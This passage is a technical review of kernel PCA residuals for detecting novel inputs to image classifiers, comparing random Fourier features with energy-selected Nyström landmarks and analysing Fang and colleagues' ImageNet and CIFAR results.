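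If the kernel is extremely narrow, the mapped vectors look like lists of independent random numbers. All M directions then have about the same variance, so q of them explain about q/M of the total, and every input has a squared residual near 1 − q/M. The detector performs at chance, as Fang and colleagues found for the Gaussian kernel on raw features. The kernel is probably too narrow if the explained variance rises almost linearly with q, which can be checked without novel data.

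### Pairing sines with cosines

Random phases also make the lengths of the mapped vectors vary, whereas under the exact Gaussian kernel every mapped vector has length 1. With M = 4,096 random cosines, the squared length has a standard deviation of 0.011, and this variation is unrelated to whether an input is novel.

Rahimi and Recht also proposed a version without phases. It draws M/2 frequencies and uses both sin(ωᵀa) and cos(ωᵀa) for each. Since sin² + cos² = 1, every mapped vector has length exactly 1. The variance of the estimated kernel value becomes (1 − k²)²/M, which for the Gaussian kernel is never larger than with random phases. The standard deviations for M = 4,096 are:

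| True kernel value | Random phases | Sine and cosine pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0110 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0.0112 | 0.0030 |
| 0.5 | 0.0138 | 0.0117 |
| 0.1 | 0.0155 | 0.0155 |
| near 0 | 0.0156 | 0.0156 |

Pairs help most when two vectors are similar and make no difference when they are far apart, so they don't solve the problems with a narrow kernel. They also halve the number of dot products. Sutherland and Schneider checked the first 100 papers citing Rahimi and Recht in a Google Scholar search. Fifteen used pairs or an equivalent, 14 used phases, and none discussed the choice. The three software libraries they knew of all used phases, as Fang and colleagues do.

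The residual is a distance in kernel space, and a distance can be inaccurate even when the kernel value is accurate. *Relative Error Embeddings for the Gaussian Kernel Distance* (2016) makes this point about very close vectors. At k = 0.999, for instance, the squared distance is 2 − 2k = 0.002, well below the typical error of 0.011 in k. Using pairs removes the problem because their error shrinks with the distance. From the variance above, their typical error in a squared distance is at most 2/√M of that distance, or about 3% for M = 4,096. *On The Relative Error of Random Fourier Features for Preserving Kernel Distance* (2022), which studies relative error, defines random Fourier features as pairs.

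Random phases do about as well as sine-cosine pairs for close vectors, though, because the errors in the two lengths and the inner product largely cancel. Switching to pairs would probably change detection only slightly, but it requires no extra computation.

Another improvement is to make the frequencies perpendicular to one another instead of drawing them independently. According to the approximation in *Orthogonal Random Features* (2016), this cuts the variance by about 92% at k = 0.61 and by 30% at k = 0.14 when there are as many frequencies as vector entries. ResNet-50 with 4,096 paired features meets this condition, since the features need 2,048 frequencies and the vectors have 2,048 entries. The benefit again disappears for very small kernel values.

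### How many features does kernel PCA need?

Sutherland and Schneider give a bound on how many features are enough to make every possible kernel value accurate. For paired features, unit vectors with 2048 entries and γ = 1, the bound requires about 19 million features, more than there are training images, to guarantee with 95% probability that no kernel value is off by more than 0.1. This guarantee covers the worst pair of points anywhere in the space, but PCA depends mainly on the directions in which real data vary.

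Theorems about PCA itself need far fewer features. Earlier analyses had called for a number roughly proportional to N, which would have cancelled the savings. Ullah and colleagues, and Sriperumbudur and Sterge (2017), in *Approximate Kernel PCA Using Random Features*, showed that fewer are enough to match the rate at which exact kernel PCA improves with more data:

| Result | Main condition | Features needed | Value for ImageNet-1K, without constants |
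|---|---|---|---|
| Ullah and colleagues | exponential decay in the spectrum of a fourth-moment operator | √N log N | 15,900 |
| Sriperumbudur and Sterge | polynomial decay of the kernel PCA eigenvalues | N^(2/3) | 11,800 |
| Sriperumbudur and Sterge | exponential decay of the kernel PCA eigenvalues | √N | 1,130 |

The results describe how M should grow with N, but only up to unspecified constants, so they neither support nor rule out M = 4,096. Fast eigenvalue decay means a few directions hold most of the variance.

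Ullah and colleagues measure how much of the squared length of new mapped vectors a q-dimensional subspace captures on average. Their condition concerns how much a single random feature's contribution varies from draw to draw. They tested the result on MNIST handwritten digits, with 20,000 training and 40,000 test images, and averaged 100 runs. With 750 random features, the subspace captured as much variance as exact kernel PCA. This was a fairly easy case, because they had picked a kernel width for which the exact method converges within a few thousand examples.

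Sriperumbudur and Sterge study the average reconstruction error. They assume that the kernel and the random features are bounded and that no two eigenvalues are equal, which rules out the symmetric circle example. They also compare the subspaces directly, which is a stricter test. In that comparison, the approximate subspace converges as fast as the exact one with more than √N features, and more slowly with fewer.

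The reconstruction error that Sriperumbudur and Sterge use differs from the detector's residual. The exact and approximate subspaces lie in different spaces, so they compare them by treating each direction as a function on the data and measuring errors by average squared function values. Under this measure, the error left by exact kernel PCA is the sum of the squared discarded eigenvalues, whereas the average squared residual in kernel space is the sum of the discarded eigenvalues. Their measure therefore gives little weight to directions with low training variance, which a detector relies on.

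Both papers give results averaged over new data from the training source, and neither studies detection. FPR95 depends instead on the largest 5% of familiar residuals and on the residuals of novel inputs. Two subspaces can agree almost perfectly on familiar data and still give very different residuals for a novel input, so the number of features a detector needs has to be found by experiment.

### Detection with more features

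Fang and colleagues (2024) varied M on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-1K while holding γ and the explained variance ratio fixed. Detection improved on both datasets as M increased. They chose M = 4m for CIFAR-10, where their network has m = 512, and M = 2m for ImageNet, citing the computation required for the eigendecomposition. Fang and colleagues (2025) found the same trend on ImageNet.

Their explanation, a closer match with the Gaussian kernel, is plausible, but with a fixed explained variance ratio, the number of kept directions q can also change with M. Further gains from accuracy alone should require increasingly large increases in M, because halving the error takes four times as many features. Going from 4,096 to 16,384 features would show whether detection has levelled off. The covariance matrix would be 16 times as large, but still manageable at about 1.1 gigabytes with four bytes per entry.

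In the 2025 paper, Fang and colleagues also used class labels to choose among the random cosines. They weighted the cosines so that images of the same class would get similar mapped vectors, and kept only a sparse subset. They fitted the weights on a random 10% of the ImageNet training features. The resulting detector did better than the original with fewer cosines, even though the weighting makes the kernel less like the Gaussian kernel.

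The explained variance ratio that works best is lower for random features than for the Nyström version. Fang and colleagues recommend a modest ratio for random features on ImageNet and suggest that the mapping concentrates the useful information in fewer components. Approximation error could also explain the lower ratio, because the directions with the least variance may mostly reflect the particular random draw. A residual confined to those directions would then be of little use for detecting novel inputs.

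### Time and memory

Fang and colleagues timed the detectors on ImageNet-1K with ResNet-50 features, using an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card. The times are for scoring one image after the network has produced its feature vector:

| Detector | Paper | Time per image | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour search, 1,281,167 vectors | 2024 and 2025 | 15.59 ms | 20 GiB |
| Cosine PCA | 2024 | 0.035 ms | 22 MiB |
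| Random features, M = 4,096 | 2024 | 0.086 ms | 29 MiB |
| Random features, M = 4,096 | 2025 | 0.464 ms | 93 MiB |
| Nyström, 2,048 landmarks | 2025 | 0.212 ms | 83 MiB |

By the 2025 figures, random features are about 34 times as fast as nearest-neighbour search and use about 1/220 of the memory. The memory figure for nearest-neighbour search corresponds to storing 1,281,167 vectors of 2048 entries as eight-byte numbers, which takes 19.5 GiB. Four-byte numbers would halve that. An approximate search over compressed vectors would narrow the gap further, but might be less accurate.

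The two papers report different memory and time for random features, even though M is the same. The 2024 memory figure, 29 MiB, covers only the matrix U and the mean, while the 2025 figure, 93 MiB, also includes the frequencies. Storing 4,096 frequencies with 2,048 entries each takes exactly 64 MiB at eight bytes per number, which accounts for the difference. The 2025 figure is therefore the better guide to what a working detector stores. The 2024 time may also be lower because it leaves out the mapping step.

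The memory figures also indicate how many directions each detector kept. At eight bytes per number, 29 MiB has room for about 930 of the 4,096 directions, and cosine PCA's 22 MiB has room for about 1,400 of 2,048.

Fang and colleagues give the complexity of random features as O(M) and that of cosine PCA as O(1), leaving out the feature dimension m and the number of directions kept, q. Each random cosine requires a dot product with m terms, so the mapping takes Mm, or 8.4 million, multiplications. Projecting the result onto 930 directions takes another 3.8 million. Cosine PCA skips the mapping, but its own projection still takes about 2.9 million multiplications, and that number grows with m and q, so its complexity isn't constant.

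The difference in computation between these detectors is small compared with what the network itself uses. ResNet-50 takes about 4 billion multiplications to process an image. Random features add about 0.3% to that, while an exhaustive nearest-neighbour search adds about 65%. Nyström took less time in the 2025 comparison, but it used half as many mapped features, so the result doesn't show that a landmark takes less computation than a random cosine.

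## Nyström approximation with selected training examples

The Nyström approximation describes each input by its similarities to M chosen training vectors, called landmarks, whereas random Fourier features do not depend on the training data. Hallgren (2021), in *Kernel PCA with the Nyström Method*, traces the approximation to a 1930 technique for integral equations, which Williams and Seeger adapted to kernels in 2001. On the ImageNet test, the Nyström approximation lowers the average FPR95 from 48.60% with random features to 38.15%. Most of this gain comes from how Fang and colleagues choose the landmarks.

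### From landmarks to a mapping

Let K_L be the M × M kernel matrix of the landmarks, and let k_z be the column of similarities between an input z and each landmark. The projection of φ(z) onto the span of the landmarks' images in kernel space is a weighted sum of those images, with weights K_L⁻¹k_z. The inner product of two such projections is

(K_L⁻¹k_a)ᵀ K_L (K_L⁻¹k_b) = k_aᵀK_L⁻¹k_b.

If K_L has eigenvectors V and eigenvalues Λ, its inverse is VΛ⁻¹Vᵀ. Giving half of the inverse to each vector produces the Nyström mapping:

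φ_M(z) = Λ^(−1/2)Vᵀk_z.

This is a list of M numbers, and φ_M(a)ᵀφ_M(b) approximates k(a,b).

The approximation is exact whenever at least one of the two inputs is a landmark. If z is the i-th landmark, k_z is the i-th column of K_L, so K_L⁻¹k_z has a 1 in place i and zeros elsewhere. The approximate inner product of z with any other input b is therefore exactly k(b, z).

For two vectors that aren't landmarks, the mapping misses any part of their similarity that comes from outside the span of the landmarks' images. For example, with landmarks (1,0) and (0,1) on the circle and γ = 1, the mapping gives the similarity of (−1,0) to itself as 0.018 instead of 1, because almost none of its image lies in that span.

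The rest of the detector is the same as with random features, except that φ_M replaces the random cosines. The score is e(z), the PCA residual of the mapped vector.

### The part outside the landmarks' span

The squared length of φ_M(z) is k_zᵀK_L⁻¹k_z. The part of φ(z) outside the landmarks' span is the uncentred all-component residual, with the landmarks as the training set. Under a Gaussian kernel, its squared length is

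1 − k_zᵀK_L⁻¹k_z.

This is 0 at a landmark and approaches 1 for an input that resembles none of them. The detector never sees it, because φ_M removes it before PCA begins. The squared distance from φ(z) to the fitted subspace is

e(z)² + 1 − ‖φ_M(z)‖²,

and the score uses only e(z)². Random features have no such gap, because their lists approximate the whole kernel, including k(z,z) = 1.

The omission matters even if every training vector is a landmark. With all four circle points as landmarks, γ = 1 and two components, the squared values are:

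| Vector | Nyström score | Outside the span | Full residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four training points, familiar | 0.187 | 0 | 0.187 |
| (0,0), novel | 0.006 | 0.580 | 0.586 |
| (10,0), novel | 0.322 | 1 | 1.322 |

The centre is equally similar to all four landmarks, so its projection lies very close to the mean of the mapped training vectors, and it scores as the most familiar point. The AUROC is 50% with the Nyström score and 100% with the full residual.

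Hallgren makes the same distinction for training data. The discarded eigenvalues of Nyström kernel PCA measure only the remaining variance within the landmarks' span. The full reconstruction error, which is the total variance in kernel space minus the kept eigenvalues, also includes the variance outside that span. When PCA keeps all M directions, the score within the span is 0 for every input, while the full residual still measures the input's distance from the span.

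Adding the missing part would take almost no extra computation, because the detector has already computed φ_M(z) and would only have to calculate its length. Fang and colleagues do not test this.

### How many landmarks kernel PCA needs

Sterge, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2019), in *Gain with no Pain*, ask how many landmarks are needed to match the error rate of exact kernel PCA. They look for the directions of greatest variance within the landmarks' span, without centring the data. Sterge and Sriperumbudur (2021), in *Statistical Optimality and Computational Efficiency of Nyström Kernel PCA*, add centring and a comparison with random features.

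The answer depends on how fast the eigenvalues fall and how many components PCA keeps. Suppose the i-th eigenvalue falls in proportion to 1/i² and PCA keeps N^(1/4) components, or about 34 for ImageNet-1K. Leaving out unknown constants, the results require:

| Approximation | Number needed | Value for ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| Landmarks chosen by leverage score | N^(1/4) log N | 470 |
| Landmarks chosen uniformly at random | N^(1/2) log N | 15,900 |
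| Random features | N^(3/4) | 38,100 |

The leverage score of training vector i is the i-th diagonal entry of K(K + NsI)⁻¹, where s is a regularization constant. Multiplied by Ns, it equals the regularized all-component residual, 1 − k_iᵀ(K + NsI)⁻¹k_i. Leverage-score sampling is therefore more likely to select training examples that the rest of the training set reproduces badly, so it needs fewer landmarks to cover sparse regions.

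These savings shrink as PCA keeps more components. In the same example, if PCA keeps √N components, or about 1,130, the number of uniformly sampled landmarks required rises to about a million. The memory use of Fang and colleagues' detector suggests that it keeps about 1,200 components, so the theory gives little assurance that 2,048 landmarks are enough.

The theorems concern the same principal directions that the detector uses, because Sterge and Sriperumbudur decompose a matrix that equals, up to a rotation, the covariance matrix of the mapped training vectors. PCA on this covariance matrix maximizes variance and recovers ordinary kernel PCA when every training vector is a landmark, although Hallgren objects that their directions do neither.

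The error in the theorems differs from the detector's score. Sterge and colleagues measure the full distance in kernel space, including the part outside the span. The comparison with random features reuses Sriperumbudur and Sterge's measure, which averages squared function values. Neither result shows how well the Nyström score separates familiar inputs from novel ones.

Sterge and colleagues also tested the approximation on several thousand images of a single handwritten digit, using 100, 500 and 1,000 uniformly sampled landmarks. With few components, its reconstruction error was close to that of exact kernel PCA, but with enough components it appeared to fall below it, which they call surprising. This is impossible in exact arithmetic, because exact kernel PCA finds the subspace with the lowest training error for a given dimension. The likely cause is rounding, since the mapping divides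 by the square roots of eigenvalues that can be close to zero. For the same reason, a detector should drop the landmark directions with the smallest eigenvalues.

### Choosing landmarks by energy

Fang and colleagues have a different aim from approximating the kernel. They want landmarks that help separate novel inputs from familiar ones. In the 2025 paper by Fang and colleagues, which *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence* accepted in 2026, the rule uses the classifier's energy. For outputs f₁, …, f_c and a temperature T, this is

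E = T log(exp(f₁/T) + … + exp(f_c/T)).

The program computes E for every training image and takes the M images with the lowest values as landmarks. For ImageNet-1K, M is 2,048, or 0.16% of the training set. The rule has no quota per class, so some classes may supply many landmarks and others none.

Fang and colleagues compared this rule with a uniform choice and with taking the images of highest energy. Each cell gives FPR95 and then AUROC, both in percent:

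| Novel inputs | Uniform | Highest energy | Lowest energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 52.28 / 88.06 | 67.04 / 83.49 | 38.61 / 91.18 |
| SUN | 61.50 / 84.59 | 75.47 / 79.73 | 43.47 / 90.20 |
| Places | 73.59 / 78.63 | 82.43 / 73.62 | 57.35 / 85.30 |
| Textures | 12.38 / 97.41 | 7.98 / 98.33 | 13.16 / 97.41 |
| Average | 49.94 / 87.17 | 58.23 / 83.79 | 38.15 / 91.02 |

Uniformly sampled landmarks do no better than random features, which have an average FPR95 of 48.60%. The landmark method uses half as many mapped features, so it might do better at equal size. But the published Nyström detector's 10-point advantage comes from its rule for selecting landmarks. Fang and colleagues attribute this advantage to the approximation's dependence on the data, but uniformly sampled landmarks also depend on the data.

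The low-energy rule lowers FPR95 by 13.7 points on iNaturalist compared with uniform landmarks, and by more on SUN and Places. It doesn't help on Textures, where the highest-energy landmarks do best.

The rule also gives the detector information beyond the feature vectors, because energy depends on the classifier's last layer. The drop from 58.40% with cosine PCA to 38.15% therefore can't be attributed to the curved subspace alone. A fairer flat-subspace baseline is cosine PCA multiplied by the energy score, which also uses the classifier's outputs and reaches 47.02%. The low-energy detector is still about 9 points better.

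With the highest-energy landmarks, FPR95 on each novel set is within 0.35 points of the value for cosine PCA without a Gaussian kernel, so the kernel adds nothing useful.

The kernel width may explain this near-tie. As γ approaches 0, the Gaussian residual approaches the cosine PCA residual, provided the landmarks point in enough different directions. If Fang and colleagues tuned γ for each rule, and no narrower kernel helped the highest-energy landmarks, they would have chosen a γ that reproduces cosine PCA. If they used one γ for all three rules, the comparison may favour the rule they tuned it for. Repeating the experiment with γ tuned separately for each rule and several uniform draws would show how much of the 11.8-point gap between uniform and low-energy landmarks is due to the rule.

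### The argument from coverage

Proposition 1 of the 2025 paper, which is unrelated to Proposition 1 of the 2024 paper, offers an explanation. It holds that moving landmarks from a uniform spread to low-energy regions can lower the detection threshold and make the accepted region more compact. The appendix proves only Proposition 2, so the support for this claim is an informal argument:

1. An input close to a landmark has a small residual.
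2. The threshold therefore depends on the familiar region that the landmarks cover worst.
3. Uniform landmarks leave the largest gaps in sparse regions near the boundary of the familiar data, where the classifier is unsure.
4. Low-energy landmarks fill those gaps, which lowers the threshold and excludes more novel inputs.

Closeness to a landmark limits the part of φ(z) outside the span, but the score leaves that part out. If an input has similarity k to some landmark, the squared length of that part is at most 1 − k², which is 0.19 at k = 0.9.

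The score has no such limit. Even at a landmark, where φ_M(z) has its maximum length of 1, the vector may point away from the principal subspace, because PCA fits that subspace to all 1.28 million training vectors and 2,048 unusual ones have little influence on it.

The threshold in these experiments accepts only 95% of familiar inputs, so the worst-covered region doesn't determine it. Suppose 100 familiar inputs have residuals 1, 2, …, 100, making the threshold 95. If better coverage lowers the largest residual from 100 to 96, the threshold doesn't move. A threshold that accepted every familiar input would depend on the largest gap in coverage, but a single odd image could also determine it.

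Moving landmarks toward the boundary also leaves fewer among ordinary images, which make up most of the familiar data. If the coverage argument is right, the residuals of these ordinary images should rise, which could raise the 95% threshold.

Low energy is plausibly but only loosely linked to sparse regions, because energy depends on the overall size of the outputs as well as on how evenly they are spread. With two classes and T = 1, outputs of 10 and 10 give an even split and an energy of 10.7. Outputs of 5 and 0 give 99.3% confidence and an energy of 5.0, so the rule would choose this example over the evenly split one.

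A classifier can also be unsure in a dense region. Images that fall between two similar dog breeds may confuse it and still have many close neighbours in the training set. Leverage scores measure sparsity directly, without using the classifier. If leverage-score landmarks performed as well as the low-energy ones, this would support the coverage explanation. If they performed like uniform landmarks, the benefit would more likely come from the classifier's information.

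A lower threshold does not by itself improve detection. For example, dividing every residual by ten lowers the threshold but leaves FPR95 unchanged. New landmarks also change the residuals of novel inputs, and detection depends on how these residuals compare with those of familiar inputs.

The accepted region also need not be compact. All inputs with no similarity to the landmarks map to the zero vector and get the same score, so the detector accepts them all if that score is below the threshold. Normalization reduces this problem by keeping every similarity above zero.

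### Landmarks as examples of novelty

A different mechanism could explain why low-energy landmarks help. Novel inputs also tend to have low energy, which is why energy works as a detection score. Low-energy training images may therefore be the familiar images that look most like novel ones. A novel input would then be close to some landmarks, and this closeness would make its mapped vector long in directions where ordinary training images vary little. Its residual would therefore be large because of its closeness to landmarks, the reverse of the coverage argument.

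For example, take two landmarks, A and B, whose similarity to each other is close enough to 0 to ignore. The mapped vector of an input is then just its similarities to A and B. Suppose ordinary familiar inputs range from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.1), with mean (0.3, 0.1), and PCA keeps the horizontal direction. The squared values are:

| Input | Similarity to A and B | Nyström score | Outside the span | Full residual |
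|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, far from both | 0.1, 0.1 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Familiar, closer to A | 0.5, 0.1 | 0 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Landmark B | 0, 1 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Novel, similar to B | 0.1, 0.7 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Novel, similar to neither | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 |

The Nyström score flags the novel input that resembles B, but it gives landmark B the highest score. The novel input that resembles neither landmark scores very low. Adding the missing part to the score would detect that input, but would also rank an ordinary familiar input (0.98) as more novel than the one resembling B (0.86).

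Whether the missing part helps therefore depends on the landmarks. When they cover the familiar data well, as on the circle, the missing part is small for familiar inputs and large for many novel ones. When they all come from the lowest-energy 0.16%, it may be large for ordinary familiar inputs too. An experiment should add it under both the uniform and the low-energy landmark selection rules, since it could improve one detector and harm the other.

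Comparing the landmarks' residuals with those of other training images would help decide between the two explanations. The landmarks' residuals should be lower if the coverage argument is right, and higher if the landmarks act as examples of novelty.

Fang and colleagues report that the Nyström detector, with the Laplacian kernel on raw features, has an AUROC below 50% on all four novel sets, so novel inputs tend to get smaller residuals than familiar ones. This may be because the novel inputs resemble no landmark and their mapped vectors shrink towards zero. The lengths of the mapped vectors aren't reported, so this explanation is a conjecture.

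### Number of landmarks and kernel width

Detection improves with more low-energy landmarks, and 1,024 of them outperform 4,096 random features. Fang and colleagues attribute the trend to a closer match with the Gaussian kernel. A closer match can't explain the advantage over random features, since both methods approximate the same kernel and the selection rule isn't designed to make the approximation more accurate.

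As the number of landmarks grows, the uniform and low-energy detectors must converge, because any selection rule gives the same approximation once it includes all the training examples. If the detector they converge to performs more like random features than like 2,048 low-energy landmarks, adding landmarks to the low-energy detector will at some point make it worse. Extending the experiment well beyond 2,048 landmarks would show whether the benefit depends on keeping them unusual.

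The Nyström detector is much more sensitive to γ than the random-feature version. Fang and colleagues suggest that an approximation built on a few selected examples needs a more precisely chosen kernel. A more specific reason may be that the approximation misses more of an input's vector as the kernel narrows. Suppose an input is at an angle of 60° to one landmark and has negligible similarity to the rest. Its mapped vector has a squared length of about exp(−2γ), which is 0.135 at γ = 1 but only 0.0003 at γ = 4. The score therefore loses nearly everything that distinguishes one such input from another. Random features also fail when the kernel is too narrow, but their mapped vectors keep a length of about 1.

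A further experiment suggests that a better kernel can reduce the average FPR95 below 38.15%. Fang and colleagues learned the Gaussian kernel's parameters by training a Gaussian process to classify the normalized ImageNet features, which requires class labels but no novel images. With the learned kernel and the same number of landmarks, the average FPR95 fell to 32.34% and the AUROC rose to 92.51%. With random features, the average FPR95 fell by a similar amount, to 42.36%, using half as many features as before.

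The Nyström detector also needs an explained variance ratio above 99%, so its score depends on directions that account for less than 1% of the variance of the mapped training vectors. This ratio measures only variance within the landmarks' span. If the landmarks represent ordinary images poorly, the kept directions may explain much less than 99% of the variance in the full kernel space.

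## Do nonlinear residuals detect novel inputs better than linear ones?

On the ImageNet test, average FPR95 is 84.41% for linear PCA on raw features and 38.15% for kernel PCA with low-energy landmarks. Three changes separate these detectors, and only one of them curves the subspace. The 2025 ablations by Fang and colleagues show how many points of FPR95 each change removes:

| Change | Average FPR95 afterwards | Fall in average | Fall on iNaturalist | Fall on Textures |
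|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (linear PCA, raw features) | 84.41% | | | |
| Normalize feature length | 58.40% | 26.0 | 28.2 | 37.9 |
| Add the Gaussian kernel (random features) | 48.60% | 9.8 | 17.2 | −0.7 |
| Switch to low-energy landmarks | 38.15% | 10.5 | 11.5 | −4.1 |

Normalization accounts for 56% of the gain in FPR95 and 79% of the gain in AUROC. The shares credited to the other two changes, the kernel and the choice of landmarks, depend slightly on their order. If the intermediate step uses uniformly sampled landmarks instead of random features, the kernel accounts for 8.5 points and the choice of landmarks for 11.8.

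The kernel's share also depends on the novel inputs, and on Textures cosine PCA is the best of the four detectors.

Textures also distorts the comparison with other methods. The landmark detector's average FPR95 is 2.5 points lower than the 40.70% of GradNorm, which scores an input by the size of a gradient at the classifier's last layer. GradNorm has the lower FPR95 on iNaturalist (31.24% against 38.61%), SUN and Places. The landmark detector leads on average only because of Textures, where its FPR95 is 13.16% against GradNorm's 46.76%, and where a linear subspace would also have beaten GradNorm.

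### Other networks and training methods

Supervised contrastive learning trains a network to give images of the same class similar feature vectors. On a ResNet-50 trained this way, Fang and colleagues (2024) report an average FPR95 of 35.47% for cosine PCA and 32.11% for random features. The kernel lowers FPR95 by 3.4 points, about a third of its reduction on the standard network. The gain is again largest on iNaturalist, at 6.2 points, and absent on Textures. Contrastive training may already concentrate each class's features in a narrow range of directions, which would leave less structure for a kernel to capture, but the experiments don't test this.

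The table below adds the 2025 landmark results and two comparisons in which the residual multiplies ReAct, the energy score computed after clipping large activations. The linear residual is cosine PCA in the first two rows and the length-corrected residual of Guan and colleagues in the other two. All figures are average FPR95:

| Network | Linear | Random features | Low-energy landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
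| ResNet-50, standard | 58.40% | 48.60% | 38.15% |
| ResNet-50, contrastive | 35.47% | 32.11% | 20.09% |
| ResNet-50, standard, with ReAct | 18.66% | 17.68% | 15.26% |
| MobileNetV2, with ReAct | 36.75% | 34.66% | 26.42% |

Kernel PCA has the lowest FPR95 in every row. But switching from random features to low-energy landmarks always changes FPR95 more than switching from linear to random features, and most of that larger change comes from information about the classifier's confidence rather than the shape of the subspace.

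On the contrastive network, the landmarks lower FPR95 on iNaturalist from 23.61% to 6.88% but raise it on Textures from 10.23% to 24.49%.

On CIFAR-10 the landmarks matter much less. With a standard ResNet-18, average FPR95 is 27.34% for random features and 25.73% for landmarks. With contrastive training, random features are slightly ahead, at 7.35% against 7.64%. Both beat nearest-neighbour search, which has 30.77% on the standard network and 11.07% on the contrastive one. The 2025 comparison doesn't include cosine PCA, so we can't tell how much of this lead comes from the kernel. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* reports 40.22% for cosine PCA on CIFAR-10, but it uses a different network, so that figure isn't directly comparable.

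A kernel can't make up for weak features either. Fang and colleagues also applied their detectors after each of ResNet-50's four blocks. With random features, FPR95 is 80.87% after the first block, 79.69% after the second, 72.38% after the third and 48.60% after the last. The choice of layer therefore matters more than whether the subspace is linear or nonlinear.

### Combining the residual with other scores

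With ReAct on ResNet-50, random features beat the length-corrected linear residual by 1.0 point on average. The whole advantage comes from Textures, where FPR95 falls from 18.67% to 12.57%. The linear residual is better by 0.2 to 1.4 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. The landmark version is better than the linear residual on all four datasets.

ReAct alone reaches 31.43% on the standard ResNet-50, lower than any kernel PCA detector alone. A practitioner who uses only one score for this network would do better with ReAct, which clips activations, than with a kernel PCA residual. The residual is useful mainly as a supplement to another score.

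The kernel helps more with some of the other scores. The 2024 experiments by Fang and colleagues put cosine PCA and random features into the same product:

| Existing score | With cosine PCA | With random features | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | 62.28% | 54.46% | 7.8 |
| Energy | 47.02% | 32.65% | 14.4 |
| ReAct | 19.73% | 17.68% | 2.1 |
| BATS | 30.29% | 24.41% | 5.9 |

The most informative row is energy, where both detectors combine the curved subspace with the classifier's energy. The simpler method, multiplying random features by energy, has an average FPR95 of 32.65%, against 38.15% for the detector that chooses low-energy landmarks, and does better on all four novel sets.

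The row also shows a 14-point advantage for the kernel when both detectors use energy, compared with 9.8 points without it, but part of the 14 may come from the scale of the residuals rather than from how they rank inputs. The product (1 − e) × energy depends on both. Suppose a familiar input has energy 10 and residual 0.1, and a novel one has energy 12 and residual 0.3. Their products are 9.0 and 8.4, which correctly puts the familiar input higher. Halving both residuals doesn't change their ranking, but the products become 9.5 and 10.2, which is the wrong order. Cosine PCA and random features produce residuals on different scales, so one may happen to balance better with energy than the other. Giving each residual its own weight in the product, and tuning that weight without the test sets, would remove this ambiguity.

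### A vision transformer on ImageNet

Kernel PCA does worse, relative to its rivals, on ViT-B/16. This vision transformer was first trained on the larger ImageNet-21K collection and then fine-tuned on ImageNet-1K. The 2025 results of Fang and colleagues include these averages:

| Detector | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Random features | 51.25% | 87.34% |
| Low-energy landmarks | 41.92% | 88.92% |
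| Both combined | 32.20% | 88.59% |
| Energy | 40.97% | 87.94% |
| ViM | 38.83% | 89.85% |
| Mahalanobis++ | 40.28% | 91.28% |
| NNGuide | 36.97% | 91.31% |

NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by similarity to confidently classified training images, beats both single kernel detectors on both measures. So do ViM, which adds a linear residual to the classifier's outputs, and Mahalanobis++. These results show that a flat subspace with class information can beat a curved one, but they don't isolate the effect of curvature because they don't include cosine PCA.

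Combining the two kernel detectors gives the lowest FPR95, but its AUROC is below that of the landmark detector alone because of its results on Textures. On that dataset, the combination has an FPR95 of 56.38% and an AUROC of 78.08%, both worse than either detector alone. Together, these figures imply that the texture images it accepts score, on average, as more familiar than 35% to 39% of ImageNet images. For random features alone, the range is 17% to 22%. A stricter threshold would therefore make the combination look worse on Textures. On iNaturalist, the combination is nearly perfect, with an FPR95 of 1.06%.

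### Learned kernels and an autoencoder

Fang and colleagues used a Gaussian process to learn the kernel from class labels, which lowered average FPR95 by about 6 points with either approximation, to 32.34% with landmarks. They also used labels to select random cosines, which gave a smaller improvement, from 48.60% to 46.59%.

The Gaussian process found a better kernel than manual tuning did, using only the training data and its labels. If it learned only a single width γ, a thorough manual search would have found the same kernel. So either the learned kernel has more parameters, such as a separate width for each feature, or the manual search was too coarse.

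Like kernel PCA, an autoencoder can give a nonlinear residual. Its encoder maps a feature vector to a hidden representation, its decoder reconstructs the vector from that representation, and the detector scores the input by the squared reconstruction error. If both parts are linear and the hidden representation has q entries, the best autoencoder reproduces PCA's principal subspace, so adding nonlinear layers is a natural way to curve that subspace. Fang and colleagues tested a version with two layers in each part, which has an average FPR95 of 60.18%, slightly worse than cosine PCA's 58.40%.

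They suggest that the training objective causes the problem, because it rewards accurate reconstruction of familiar features and doesn't reward separating them from novel ones. But PCA has the same objective, and so does kernel PCA in kernel space. The size of the hidden representation is a more specific possible explanation. PCA detects novelty only because it discards directions, whereas this hidden representation has 2,048 entries, as many as the feature vector, so the network could in principle copy every input and leave no residual.

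The comparison also depends on normalization. Fang and colleagues specify normalized features for the Gaussian process but not for the autoencoder. If the autoencoder received raw features, the right baseline is linear PCA's 84.41%, and nonlinearity lowered that figure by 24 points. If it received normalized features, nonlinearity gave no improvement. Testing an autoencoder with a smaller hidden representation on both raw and normalized features would show whether nonlinearity helps.

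### An independent benchmark

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, by Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, tests both linear and kernel PCA residuals, along with 20 other scores. The familiar data are CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with its classes merged into 20, and TinyImageNet. The main networks are a 13-layer convolutional network (VGG-13) trained from scratch in three ways and a vision transformer fine-tuned from pre-trained weights. Each combination has five training runs, so the results don't depend on a single network.

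The benchmark groups novel sets into near, mid and far by their distance from the familiar data, measured with the image and text representations of CLIP, a separate model. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. The mid sets are SVHN (house-number digits) and three sets of small scene images, and the far sets are Places365 and Textures.

The linear residual is Guan and colleagues' length-corrected version. The kernel detector applies the cosine-Gaussian kernel with 2,000 to 5,000 low-energy landmarks, so it also uses the classifier's outputs. The benchmark's main measure, AUGRC, is the share of all inputs that are wrongly accepted, averaged over all thresholds. For a fixed mix of familiar and novel inputs, it ranks detectors in the same order as AUROC.

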